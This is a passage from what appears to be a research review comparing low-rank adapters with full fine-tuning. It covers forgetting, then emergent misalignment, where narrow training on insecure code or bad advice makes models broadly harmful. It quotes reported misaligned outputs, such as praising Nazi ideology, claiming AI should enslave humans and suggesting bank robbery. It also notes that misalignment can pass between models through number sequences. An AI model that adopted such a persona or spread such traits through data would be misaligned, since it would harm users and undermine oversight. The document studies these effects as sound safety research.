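These pushes are tiny but point in a consistent direction. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a weight whose gradients are always around 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves almost as far per step as one with much larger gradients. Han and colleagues prevented this by raising ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. This cuts the step for such a weight to about 0.05% of the full size.

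One study trained several models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on Korean text while freezing different groups of weights. In five of the six models, freezing the output weights with the smallest typical gradients cut forgetting by 31% to 51% without reducing learning. Freezing an equal number of weights in the layers between the input and the output cut forgetting by only 0.4% to 12%. The sixth model collapsed at its chosen learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

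If adapters forget less because the output layer is frozen, training that layer too should remove the advantage. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B with rank-16 adapters. Forgetting is the average rise in loss on old kinds of text, and learning is the fall in loss on Korean, both in nats per token (the usual unit of loss with natural logarithms).

| Training | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|
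| Full fine-tuning | 0.6285 | 0.3764 |
| Full fine-tuning, larger ε for output layer | 0.2019 | 0.3968 |
| Adapter, output layer frozen | 0.1210 | 0.2326 |
| Adapter, output layer trained | 2.8204 | 0.1938 |
| Adapter, output layer trained with larger ε | 0.2517 | 0.2660 |

Training the output layer multiplied forgetting 23-fold. Loss on old text rose by 2.82 nats, which made perplexity about 17 times as high. With the larger ε, most of this forgetting disappeared, and the adapter learned more than it had with the output layer frozen.

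Han and colleagues give three caveats. First, the comparison shows the output layer's effect when an adapter is present, but low rank also protects against forgetting. When they trained all of TinyLlama except its output layer at the adapter's high learning rate, without an adapter, forgetting reached 5.13 nats and the model got worse at Korean. Second, the adapters trained at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so only the three adapter rows can be compared directly. Third, Qwen uses the same weights for its input and output embeddings, so training the output layer also separated the two. TinyLlama already keeps them separate, and training its output layer still increased forgetting 16.3-fold, from 0.062 to 1.018 nats.

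In other TinyLlama results, full fine-tuning at its own best learning rate caused 0.355 nats of forgetting, and freezing the output layer reduced this to 0.188. The reduction is 57% of the gap between full fine-tuning and the adapter, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from training the output layer. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the adapter learned 27% less than the model with the frozen output layer.

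LoRA's large advantage in the table also depends heavily on using the learning rate that gave full fine-tuning its best score on Korean. At less than a third of that rate, full fine-tuning of Qwen forgot only 0.137 nats and still learned 0.319. The adapter forgot 12% less but also learned 27% less. Comparisons that tune each method only for the new task can therefore exaggerate how much low rank reduces forgetting.

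Under this explanation, unlike the others, token counts taken before training should predict where forgetting will be worst. For each of three models, Han and colleagues measured the share of tokens in the old text that were rare in the new data. The share was lowest when the new data was mathematics, higher for code and highest for Korean, and forgetting followed the same order. This may help explain why LoRA's advantage in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues was large on code and small on mathematics, since their mathematical web data was mostly English.

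The output layer cannot explain all forgetting, though. Biderman and colleagues put no adapters on it, yet when they trained on mathematics, their rank-256 adapter caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, and lower ranks caused less. Marchetta and colleagues also freeze the old task's output weights in their theory, so all the forgetting there comes from changes to shared features. When Han and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, freezing the output layer removed at most 3% of the forgetting in two Pythia models and 12% in Qwen, while freezing the MLP layers removed 28% to 45%.

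### Which weights an adapter changes

A method for reducing forgetting offers another way to compare these explanations. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimated how sensitive the model's performance on old tasks was to each adapter weight, and penalised changes to the most sensitive ones. The penalty is

λ Σᵢ sᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

where wᵢ⁰ is an adapter weight's starting value, sᵢ is its average squared gradient on data like the old tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters and tested it on the same three old tasks that Biderman and colleagues had used.

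| Method | Old tasks (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Sensitivity penalty, set for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Sensitivity penalty, set for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty on all weights, set for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal penalty on all weights, set for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LoRA with the sensitivity penalty retained four more points than ordinary LoRA and learned almost as well. Rank was the same throughout, so forgetting can vary a lot even at a fixed rank. Sliwa and colleagues estimated sensitivity with data from the tasks they used to measure forgetting, and users may not have such data. Using data from only one of the three tasks still reduced forgetting on the other two.

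The equal penalty is more useful for explaining forgetting. When tuned to favor learning, it recovered 2.4 points without reducing the new-task score, and the sensitivity penalty did only slightly better. Much of the forgetting in ordinary LoRA may therefore come from changes larger than the task requires. Knowing which weights matter helped more when the penalty was strong, because a strong equal penalty lowered the new-task score by 6.4 points.

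*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) says the theory behind LoRA's resistance to forgetting is still poorly understood, and existing comparisons vary too many things at once to settle it. A more decisive experiment would train one model on code and on English mathematics with LoRA, with full fine-tuning, and with full fine-tuning that leaves the output layer frozen. It would run each method at several learning rates and compare models with the same loss on the new task. If the output layer is the main cause, freezing it should remove most of LoRA's advantage on code but make little difference on mathematics. If the size of the update matters most, models with equally large updates should forget about equally, regardless of method. The experiment could then test whether any remaining differences between adapters of equal norm are related to their intruder dimensions or to the angle between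 the old and new tasks.

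## How narrow training with an adapter produces broad misalignment

Besides causing forgetting, fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to the fine-tuning data, even though the model stays fluent and capable. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. It also praised Nazi ideology, asserted that AI should enslave humans, and gave violent or illegal advice to users who had asked harmless questions.

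### How researchers measure it

Betley and colleagues ask a model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sample many answers to each question, and GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense does not count.

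By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The effect was much weaker in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which was trained with a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer and gave misaligned answers 4.7% of the time.

Such low rates are sensitive to the scoring rules. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and found that 6.6% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.8% of all answers, or 4.0% when they did not count answers written as code. An adapter trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers out of 400.

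Betley and colleagues also found no comparable effect in GPT-4o after training on secure code. They found none either when they kept the insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for it, for example to teach a class about security. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the misalignment. They suggest that it depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal.

### Which training data have this effect

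Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger for broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and found misaligned answers 4.75% of the time after training on insecure code, 25.1% after bad medical advice, and 0.25% after good medical advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other areas, including law, car maintenance and mathematics (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The training produced broad misalignment in all eight cases. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only once three quarters of the code was wrong.

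More openly harmful training data do not necessarily cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt had four datasets rated for how explicit the harm was, and fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each. The model trained on extreme sports advice, which had the highest rating (66 out of 100), gave misaligned answers 6.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the model trained on bad medical advice, which was rated 48.

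The training data that causes misalignment may not look harmful. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. GPT-4o then showed some misalignment, mostly on questions worded like the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment can pass from one model to another through number sequences even after researchers remove such numbers.

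Models trained on insecure code also show more misalignment when the prompt resembles their training data. Asking for answers in a Python template increased misalignment in every model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, including some that had shown none without the template. The standard eight questions can therefore miss misalignment that depends on the format.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the topic of a question from the kind of help it asks for. They trained adapters on harmful answers for each combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread easily across topics but less easily across tasks. This may be partly because some questions leave more room for harm. A request for financial advice can have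 a plausible but dangerous answer, while a bad summary of a mathematics text is more likely to be just wrong.

### A persona the model already has

Training a model to write insecure code can also change its views on politics. Wang and colleagues explain this by what the model learned in pretraining, when it learned to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over flawed code without a warning, so making the model act more like that character lowers the training loss, and the model picks up the character's other habits too.

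To look for such characters, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, using 44 questions chosen because they might draw out misaligned answers, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then added each of these to the original model's activations to see which caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

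The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. It also responded to "jailbreak" prompts that ask a model to play a role to get around its safety training. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity increased more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. In some cases it rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared.

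In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", reinforcement learning also made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned when it was rewarded for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a single number and conveys far less information than a written example. The paper suggests that rewards can produce such a broad change by drawing on something the model already represents.

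The toxic persona is only part of the explanation. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and different training data increased different combinations of features. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour. As Drake and Eberstadt point out, Wang and colleagues do not report whether they trained all of GPT-4o's weights, so these experiments may provide no direct evidence about adapters.

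In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others found similar directions without a sparse autoencoder. Their method starts from a written description of a trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Researchers prompt a model to show or suppress the trait, average its activations for each, and subtract one average from the other. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality and could be used to control the change.

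These vectors can be found well before a model learns to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed vectors for traits such as "evil" and found that they changed throughout pretraining, but mostly early on. This fits the finding by Betley and colleagues that a base model, which has had no alignment training, also became misaligned after training on insecure code. However, that model answered everything in code, so it was sometimes hard to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code.

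### Moving and removing the direction

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already had, adding the corresponding direction should also evoke that persona in a model that never had the harmful training. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a persona direction by averaging the activations of adapted models on misaligned answers and subtracting the average on aligned ones. They then added it to the activations of a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. For example, they added a direction from an adapted instruction-tuned model to the raw base model.

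Across three training runs, 2.83% of answers were misaligned when this direction was added, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth run had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction. The effect is small, at about 17 extra misaligned answers per thousand, but it appeared on all eight questions. On twenty questions not used to compute the direction, the base model's rate was 6.3% with the direction added, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with nothing added.

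When Drake and Eberstadt added the direction to the ordinary instruction-tuned model from which the adapted one had been trained, none of 800 answers was misaligned. A persona vector built in that same instruction-tuned model with Chen and Arditi's method, and added at the same strength, raised the rate to 11.5%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that their direction contains parts specific to the adapted model that do not represent misalignment in the instruction-tuned model. They have not tested this, and it does not explain why the base model did respond to the direction.

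Removing a direction tests whether a misaligned model depends on it. Drake and Eberstadt used a model that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, because it gave enough misaligned answers to show a reduction. Subtracting the component along the model's own persona direction from each activation in a band of layers cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction gave a rate of about 22%.

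Removing a persona direction computed from insecure-code training did not reduce misalignment in this medical model, and neither did removing the independently built persona vector. So harmful datasets do not all strengthen a single persona direction. After adjusting for activations varying much more in some directions than in others, the directions for code and medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and those for other pairs of datasets had similarities of 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

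### Pushing against the persona during training

Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from the persona while it trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment. The table compares the percentage of misaligned answers in this experiment with the percentages in two others, in which they removed the persona direction completely.

| Intervention | Model and data | None | Persona direction | Random direction |
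|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed after training | 32B, fully fine-tuned on medical advice | 21.4 | 9.8 | about 22 |
| Steered away during training | 32B, fully fine-tuned on medical advice | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |
| Steered away during training | 7B, fully fine-tuned on medical advice | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 |
| Removed during training | 32B, adapter on insecure code | 4.75 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

The increase appeared in all three training runs at each model size, so it is unlikely to be noise. Drake and Eberstadt explain it as compensation. Suppose that fitting the medical data requires a shift of 3 units along the persona direction, and that the experimenter subtracts 2 units throughout training. The weights then have to learn a shift of 5, and all 5 remain when the subtraction stops. Chen and Arditi's group had used the same effect in reverse, adding a persona vector during training so that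 the weights had to learn less of the trait.

The result supports the idea that the persona is involved, since random directions did not have this effect. It counts against the simpler idea that any push away from the harmful solution is enough for training to find a harmless one.

Drake and Eberstadt think the outcome depends on the training data. They argue that with insecure code, the persona is a shortcut, and a model that cannot use it will learn the coding task another way. With bad medical advice, they argue, the persona is part of a solution spread over many directions in the weights, so training restores whatever the experimenter removes.

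This may be right, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Steering subtracts a fixed amount, which the weights can offset. Removal deletes the whole component along the direction, however large it becomes, so the model cannot compensate along that direction in the affected layers. The insecure-code experiment also trained an adapter, while the medical ones used full fine-tuning. Removing the direction completely while training an adapter on medical advice would show whether the data make the difference.

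They also steered towards the persona during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and the rate stayed at 0.50%. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction during training is not enough to make it misaligned. But if training compensates for the steering, the weights should have less of the persona left to learn, so we would expect this result even if the persona were entirely responsible for the misalignment.

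### Inoculation

Changing the training prompts can also prevent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then test the model without that request. Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had asked for. In three training runs, the adapters gave no misaligned answers in 800, compared with about 5% without inoculation. Their shift along the persona direction also fell almost to zero.

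This resembles the earlier control in which users asked for insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt argue that a helpful assistant would also write insecure code if asked to, so acting like a malicious character no longer lowers the training loss. To check whether acting this way normally lowers the loss, they measured how the loss changed as they steered the original model slightly towards the persona. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction. But it was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit did not depend on security flaws. The direction may partly represent something useful for writing any code.

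Inoculation also weakened the narrow behaviour, reducing the share of insecure code on ordinary coding requests from about 28% to 10%. The adapter may simply have learned to write insecure code when asked. In that case, neither the narrow behaviour nor the broad one would appear without the request, whether or not a persona connects them.

Experiments with other defences give some independent support to the idea that broad misalignment is the easier solution for training to find. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained rank-32 adapters with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities. This greatly reduced broad misalignment but made some harmless tasks harder to learn. A penalty for changing activations did not prevent misalignment. They also describe a study by Turner and colleagues in which a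 penalty similar to the one on output probabilities produced a model that had learned only the narrow task. That model had a higher training loss, and it became broadly misaligned after a little more training without the penalty.

### How robust is the effect?

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that harmless data from almost any combination of topic and task restored alignment.

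Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how much such results show. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In their initial results, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so the brief correction seemed to have made it immune.

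Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They write in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but the result they describe in detail is only that the immunity disappeared. Even this narrower result shows that a superficial property of the data can change what an experiment appears to show, and answer lengths would be worth checking in other realignment studies.

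Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment in the adapter's weights. Turner and colleagues had reported that a rank-one adapter's direction turned sharply at about the time misalignment appeared. The test for such a turn compares the adapter's weights at one training step with its weights five steps earlier and five steps later. Rao and colleagues saw one sharp turn, around step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with a rise in misalignment. In later rounds the direction kept wavering whether the model was becoming more aligned or less.

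This makes turns in the weights a poor warning sign. The result is also a weak test of the persona explanation, because Rao and colleagues did not measure movement along a persona direction, and an adapter can turn for many reasons unrelated to personas. Switching back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour does not count against that explanation either, since a little more training could presumably weaken a persona that a little training had strengthened.

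Training an adapter on a narrow task does not always produce broad misalignment. In one of the five runs by Drake and Eberstadt, the instruction-tuned model with an adapter trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time, the same rate as its control trained on secure code.

### Amplified or rerouted?

"Amplified" fits the evidence better than the other description. The base model already distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones to some extent. When Drake and Eberstadt used its activations to tell them apart, a randomly chosen misaligned answer scored higher than a randomly chosen aligned one about 89% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

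The adapters' effects on activations also suggest that training on insecure code moves the model towards the persona, rather than simply wearing away its alignment training. Adapters trained on secure and on insecure code moved the instruction-tuned model back towards the base model by about the same amount, but only insecure code moved it towards the persona. The shift's cosine similarity with the persona direction was 0.11 for insecure code and 0.00 for secure code. On a separate set of texts, however, the insecure-code adapter moved the model slightly away from the persona, though less than the secure-code adapter did.

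The evidence from weights is more mixed. In adapters trained on insecure code, updates were concentrated along Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. They expected the same pattern along the independently built persona vector but did not find it. They had computed their own direction from the answers of adapted models, so some of the concentration may be due to how they chose that direction.

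Harmful fine-tuning amplifies some features but also makes others less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of these less active features realigned the model, but weakening many of them in the original model did little to misalign it. A misaligned model thus seems to have lost some of its usual behaviour as well as gained a persona.

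None of these experiments traced a circuit, and a direction in activation space is not a mechanism by itself. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features", which give access to many circuits already present in the weights. If so, the circuits beyond the gateway could be unchanged but more active, while the path leading to it is new. After fine-tuning, a harmless question about money sometimes activates the malicious character's way of answering instead of the helpful assistant's. An adapter could cause this by pushing every activation towards the persona, which would be amplification, or by building a connection from ordinary questions to the persona, which would be closer to rerouting. Both would produce a similar average shift along the persona direction, so distinguishing them would require tracing what activates the persona in the original and the adapted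 model.

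## Whether low rank makes broad misalignment more likely

Betley and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune every open model in which they first found emergent misalignment. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, posted soon afterwards, members of the team asked whether full fine-tuning would have the same effect and whether the adapter's rank mattered. Some researchers suspect that restricting training to a few directions pushes a model towards a broad change of character, although one might expect an adapter to be safer because it can change less.

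### The limited-capacity hypothesis

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), a short study from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that learning to write insecure code as a separate skill would require new features, such as ones that pick a suitable flaw for each request. A low-rank adapter has limited room for these, but it can easily strengthen features the model already has, such as a malicious persona. Cundy compares this to method acting.

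If the hypothesis is right, misalignment should be most common at intermediate ranks. An adapter of very low rank should learn too little to change the model much, and one of very high rank should learn the narrow skill, as full fine-tuning would. A commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* had also predicted that higher ranks would favour the narrow skill, but hoped to produce strong misalignment at rank 1.

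Cundy repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. Loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily as rank rose. Misalignment started low, peaked near rank 50 and then fell, as predicted.

The peak is weak evidence, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, which asked for the model's wish and a quick way to make money. Other questions followed different patterns. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts none if such adapters are effectively unconstrained. Changing the random seed can shift the misalignment rate by more than the whole effect, since five rank-32 adapters in a later study had rates from 0.12% to 5.5%.

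Low numerical precision and the scoring method both affect the high-rank results. Cundy stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision above rank 192 to save memory. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a blog post about a 4-bit, rank-32 experiment on the same model, reports that the model collapsed into answering in code instead of becoming misaligned. Low precision cannot explain a decline that begins near rank 50, but the scoring might. Adapters with lower loss answered in code more often, and the judge tended to mark those answers incoherent, which excluded them from the count of misaligned answers.

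It is also unclear in what sense these adapters lack capacity. A rank-1 adapter on every linear layer of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 8 million trained parameters. It could store about 17 million bits, using Thinking Machines' working estimate of two bits per parameter. The 6,000 coding examples contain at most about 6 million tokens, or 6 million bits at one bit per token, so even a rank-1 adapter has room to memorise them. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about which solutions training can easily find than about how much an adapter can store.

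### The same data with and without an adapter

Cundy did not have enough memory to run full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. Both methods used the same data, starting weights, prompt format and number of training steps, and the low-rank runs used rank-32 adapters on all linear layers. The insecure-code figures below combine four training runs, and the medical figures come from one.

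| Training data | Starting model | Misaligned with LoRA (%) | Misaligned with full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Instruction-tuned | 3.41 | 0.34 |
| Insecure code | Base | 1.84 | 0.06 |
| Bad medical advice | Instruction-tuned | 25.1 | 22.1 |
| Bad medical advice | Base | 28.5 | 21.3 |

Across four runs taken together, models trained on insecure code with LoRA were clearly more misaligned than their secure-code controls, and fully fine-tuned models were not. In one of the four, the instruction-tuned model with an adapter was no more misaligned than its control. A fifth run matched the overall pattern, with 4.75% of answers misaligned for LoRA and 0.12% for full fine-tuning. The training software did not cause the difference, because when Drake and Eberstadt trained an adapter with the program and learning rate they had used for full fine-tuning, 3.5% of its answers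 were misaligned.

The tenfold gap arises partly because the fully fine-tuned model answered most of the questions in code, although none of them concerned programming. The rates count misaligned prose as a share of all answers, including code. In the three runs with a full breakdown, LoRA gave 123 misaligned answers out of 2,400 and full fine-tuning gave 12. But only about 1,800 of the LoRA answers and 360 of the full fine-tuning answers were coherent prose. Among those, the misalignment rate was 6.8% for LoRA and 3.4% for full fine-tuning, a twofold gap.

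The gap was wider in a fully fine-tuned model that wrote more prose. When Drake and Eberstadt halved the learning rate, the model gave 429 coherent prose answers, of which 7 (1.6%) were misaligned. They also fully fine-tuned the Coder version of the model and asked it to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose to about 90%. At most 1.8% of that prose was misaligned. LoRA therefore probably produced more misalignment from insecure code than full fine-tuning did, but much less than ten times as much.

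The learning rates in the main comparison probably did not suit both methods equally well. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning, but here full fine-tuning had twice LoRA's rate. Full fine-tuning also fitted the training data less well, with a final loss of 0.20 to 0.22, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for LoRA in the same program. Lowering its rate to 0.000003 reduced its loss to 0.159. At that rate, 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, compared with 28 of 800 for LoRA, but only 196 of the 800 answers from full fine-tuning were coherent prose.

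These losses count against the limited-capacity hypothesis. If LoRA models took on a malicious character because they could not learn the coding task properly, full fine-tuning should fit the task better. In the main comparison, full fine-tuning fitted the task worse and still produced less misalignment.

### Rank and learning rate

Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank, with one training run at each. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Among prose answers, the rate fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, so a change in format explains only part of the decline. This supports the idea that low rank encourages broad misalignment, although misalignment peaked at rank 1, not near rank 50.

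They report that higher ranks learned the narrow skill better, which the hypothesis also predicts. The share of answers containing insecure code rose from 1.4% at rank 1 to 5.4% at rank 64, but this appears to be mainly because the rank-64 model wrote more code. The share of coherent code that was insecure was nearly the same, at 10.3% for rank 1 and 10.2% for rank 64.

Drake and Eberstadt repeated the rank 1 and rank 64 runs at a lower and a higher learning rate to separate the effect of rank from that of the amount of training. They had predicted that rank 1 would produce more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate. The table lists the runs in order of final training loss.

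| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, prose only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8 | 19.6 |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The prediction failed at the lowest learning rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing and only the rank-64 adapter became misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the results across the series to rank and learning rate together.

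As the loss falls, the share of misaligned prose answers rises to a single peak and then declines. Broad misalignment may appear once an adapter has partly learned the data and fade as it learns more. Cundy's peak would fit this pattern, since loss in that study fell steadily with rank. But the rank-32 adapter from the main series does not fit. Its loss was no higher than that of the rank-64 adapter trained at the same learning rate, yet 6.6% of its prose answers were misaligned, about twice the rank-64 adapter's share. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could come from rank or from the random seed.

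### Movement towards the persona

If low-rank training relies on a malicious character the model already represents, the update should point towards that character more than a full fine-tuning update does. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in the weights of late layers. Let p be their persona direction, scaled to length 1, and let d be the number of dimensions in the model's activations. For an update ΔW to a matrix that writes to those activations, they compute

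enrichment = d × ‖pᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

Enrichment is the share of the update's squared norm that lies along p, divided by the average share for a random direction, so a value of 1 is what we would expect by chance. For the instruction-tuned model trained on insecure code, enrichment was 3.7 with LoRA and about 1.4 with full fine-tuning.

The model has 5,120 dimensions, so an enrichment of 3.7 means that 0.07% of the update's squared norm lies along the persona direction. That small part could still affect behaviour. But enrichment is a proportion, so a full fine-tuning update could have an equally large component along the persona direction and score lower because it also changes many other directions. Enrichment was also lower for the independently built persona vector, between 1.04 and 1.49 in every case.

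They also measured how training shifted the model's average activations. The cosine similarity between this shift and the persona direction was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. LoRA appeared to move the model towards the persona, while full fine-tuning appeared to move it away.

These figures come from the answers that Drake and Eberstadt had used to find the persona direction, and their signs depend on that choice of text. On 200 answers that the original instruction-tuned model gave to other questions, the values were −0.03 at rank 1, −0.04 at rank 32, −0.08 at rank 64 and −0.21 after full fine-tuning. The order of the models is the same, but on this text they all move away from the persona.

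Averaged over four runs, the similarity to the persona after full fine-tuning was −0.07 for both insecure and secure code. The movement away from the persona therefore seems to be a general effect of fully fine-tuning this model on code, and doesn't show that full fine-tuning had found a narrow solution to the insecure-code task.

### Openly harmful training data

Low rank is not necessary for broad misalignment, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced it about 22% of the time. LoRA's rates on the same data were slightly higher, but with one run each, the difference could come from the random seed.

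Drake and Eberstadt explain this by proposing two routes to misalignment. Insecure code is far from the model's representation of misalignment, so a model trained on it adopts a misaligned persona only when the training method makes a solution specific to insecure code hard to find. Bad medical advice is much closer, so learning it well leads to broad misalignment under any method. They acknowledge that their direct measure of this distance barely separates the two datasets, and rely instead on how much the training loss depends on the persona.

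Steering each of four fully fine-tuned models along its persona direction changed the loss at a different rate. The slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. Misalignment rates followed the same order. However, the slopes were measured after training. Becoming misaligned may itself make a model depend on its persona direction, so the slopes do not show that the persona's usefulness caused the misalignment.

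Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on artificial tasks, each with one answer labelled aligned and another labelled misaligned, and then trained it to give the misaligned answer in one setting. Misalignment spread further for tasks the model had already learned well than for harder ones. This result fits less easily with the idea that a model turns to misalignment because the narrow task is difficult. It is only indirect evidence, because the experiment covered only six tasks, did not vary rank, and used "misaligned" answers that had no harmful meaning.

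Drake and Eberstadt also tested the effect of reducing rank after training, by keeping only the strongest directions of a full fine-tuning update. For models trained on bad medical advice, misalignment increased steadily as they kept more directions. For models trained on insecure code, at most 1.5% of answers were misaligned at any rank, and the result for secure code was similar. An update therefore doesn't cause misalignment just because it has few directions. If low rank matters, it must be because it changes what the model learns during training.

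They also tried to rule out the size of the update as the cause. They penalised changes to the weights during full fine-tuning on insecure code, and misalignment stayed at or below 1.12%. But even the weakest penalty cut the share of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, so these models had hardly learned the narrow behaviour. The test is therefore little evidence of what a smaller update would do if the model still learned the task.

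In a model that handles both images and text, misalignment increased with rank. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Google's Gemma3-4B on 1,500 examples that pair photographs of faces with racist stereotypes. They then asked it unrelated questions, sampled three answers to each, and had another model score the worst of the three from 0 (aligned) to 100. On questions about images, the average score rose from 39.1 at rank 8 to 70.7 at rank 128 and 71.4 at rank 256. On text-only questions, the average rose from 1.2 at rank 8, about the same as before training, to 41.2 at rank 128.

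The exact score at rank 8 is uncertain because Gulati and Raval give the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a rank-128 adapter trained on data that was only 10% harmful. One of the two figures may be a copying error. The upward trend does not depend on the rank-8 score, since it also appeared on text-only questions and when they averaged the three scores.

### Evidence from other models

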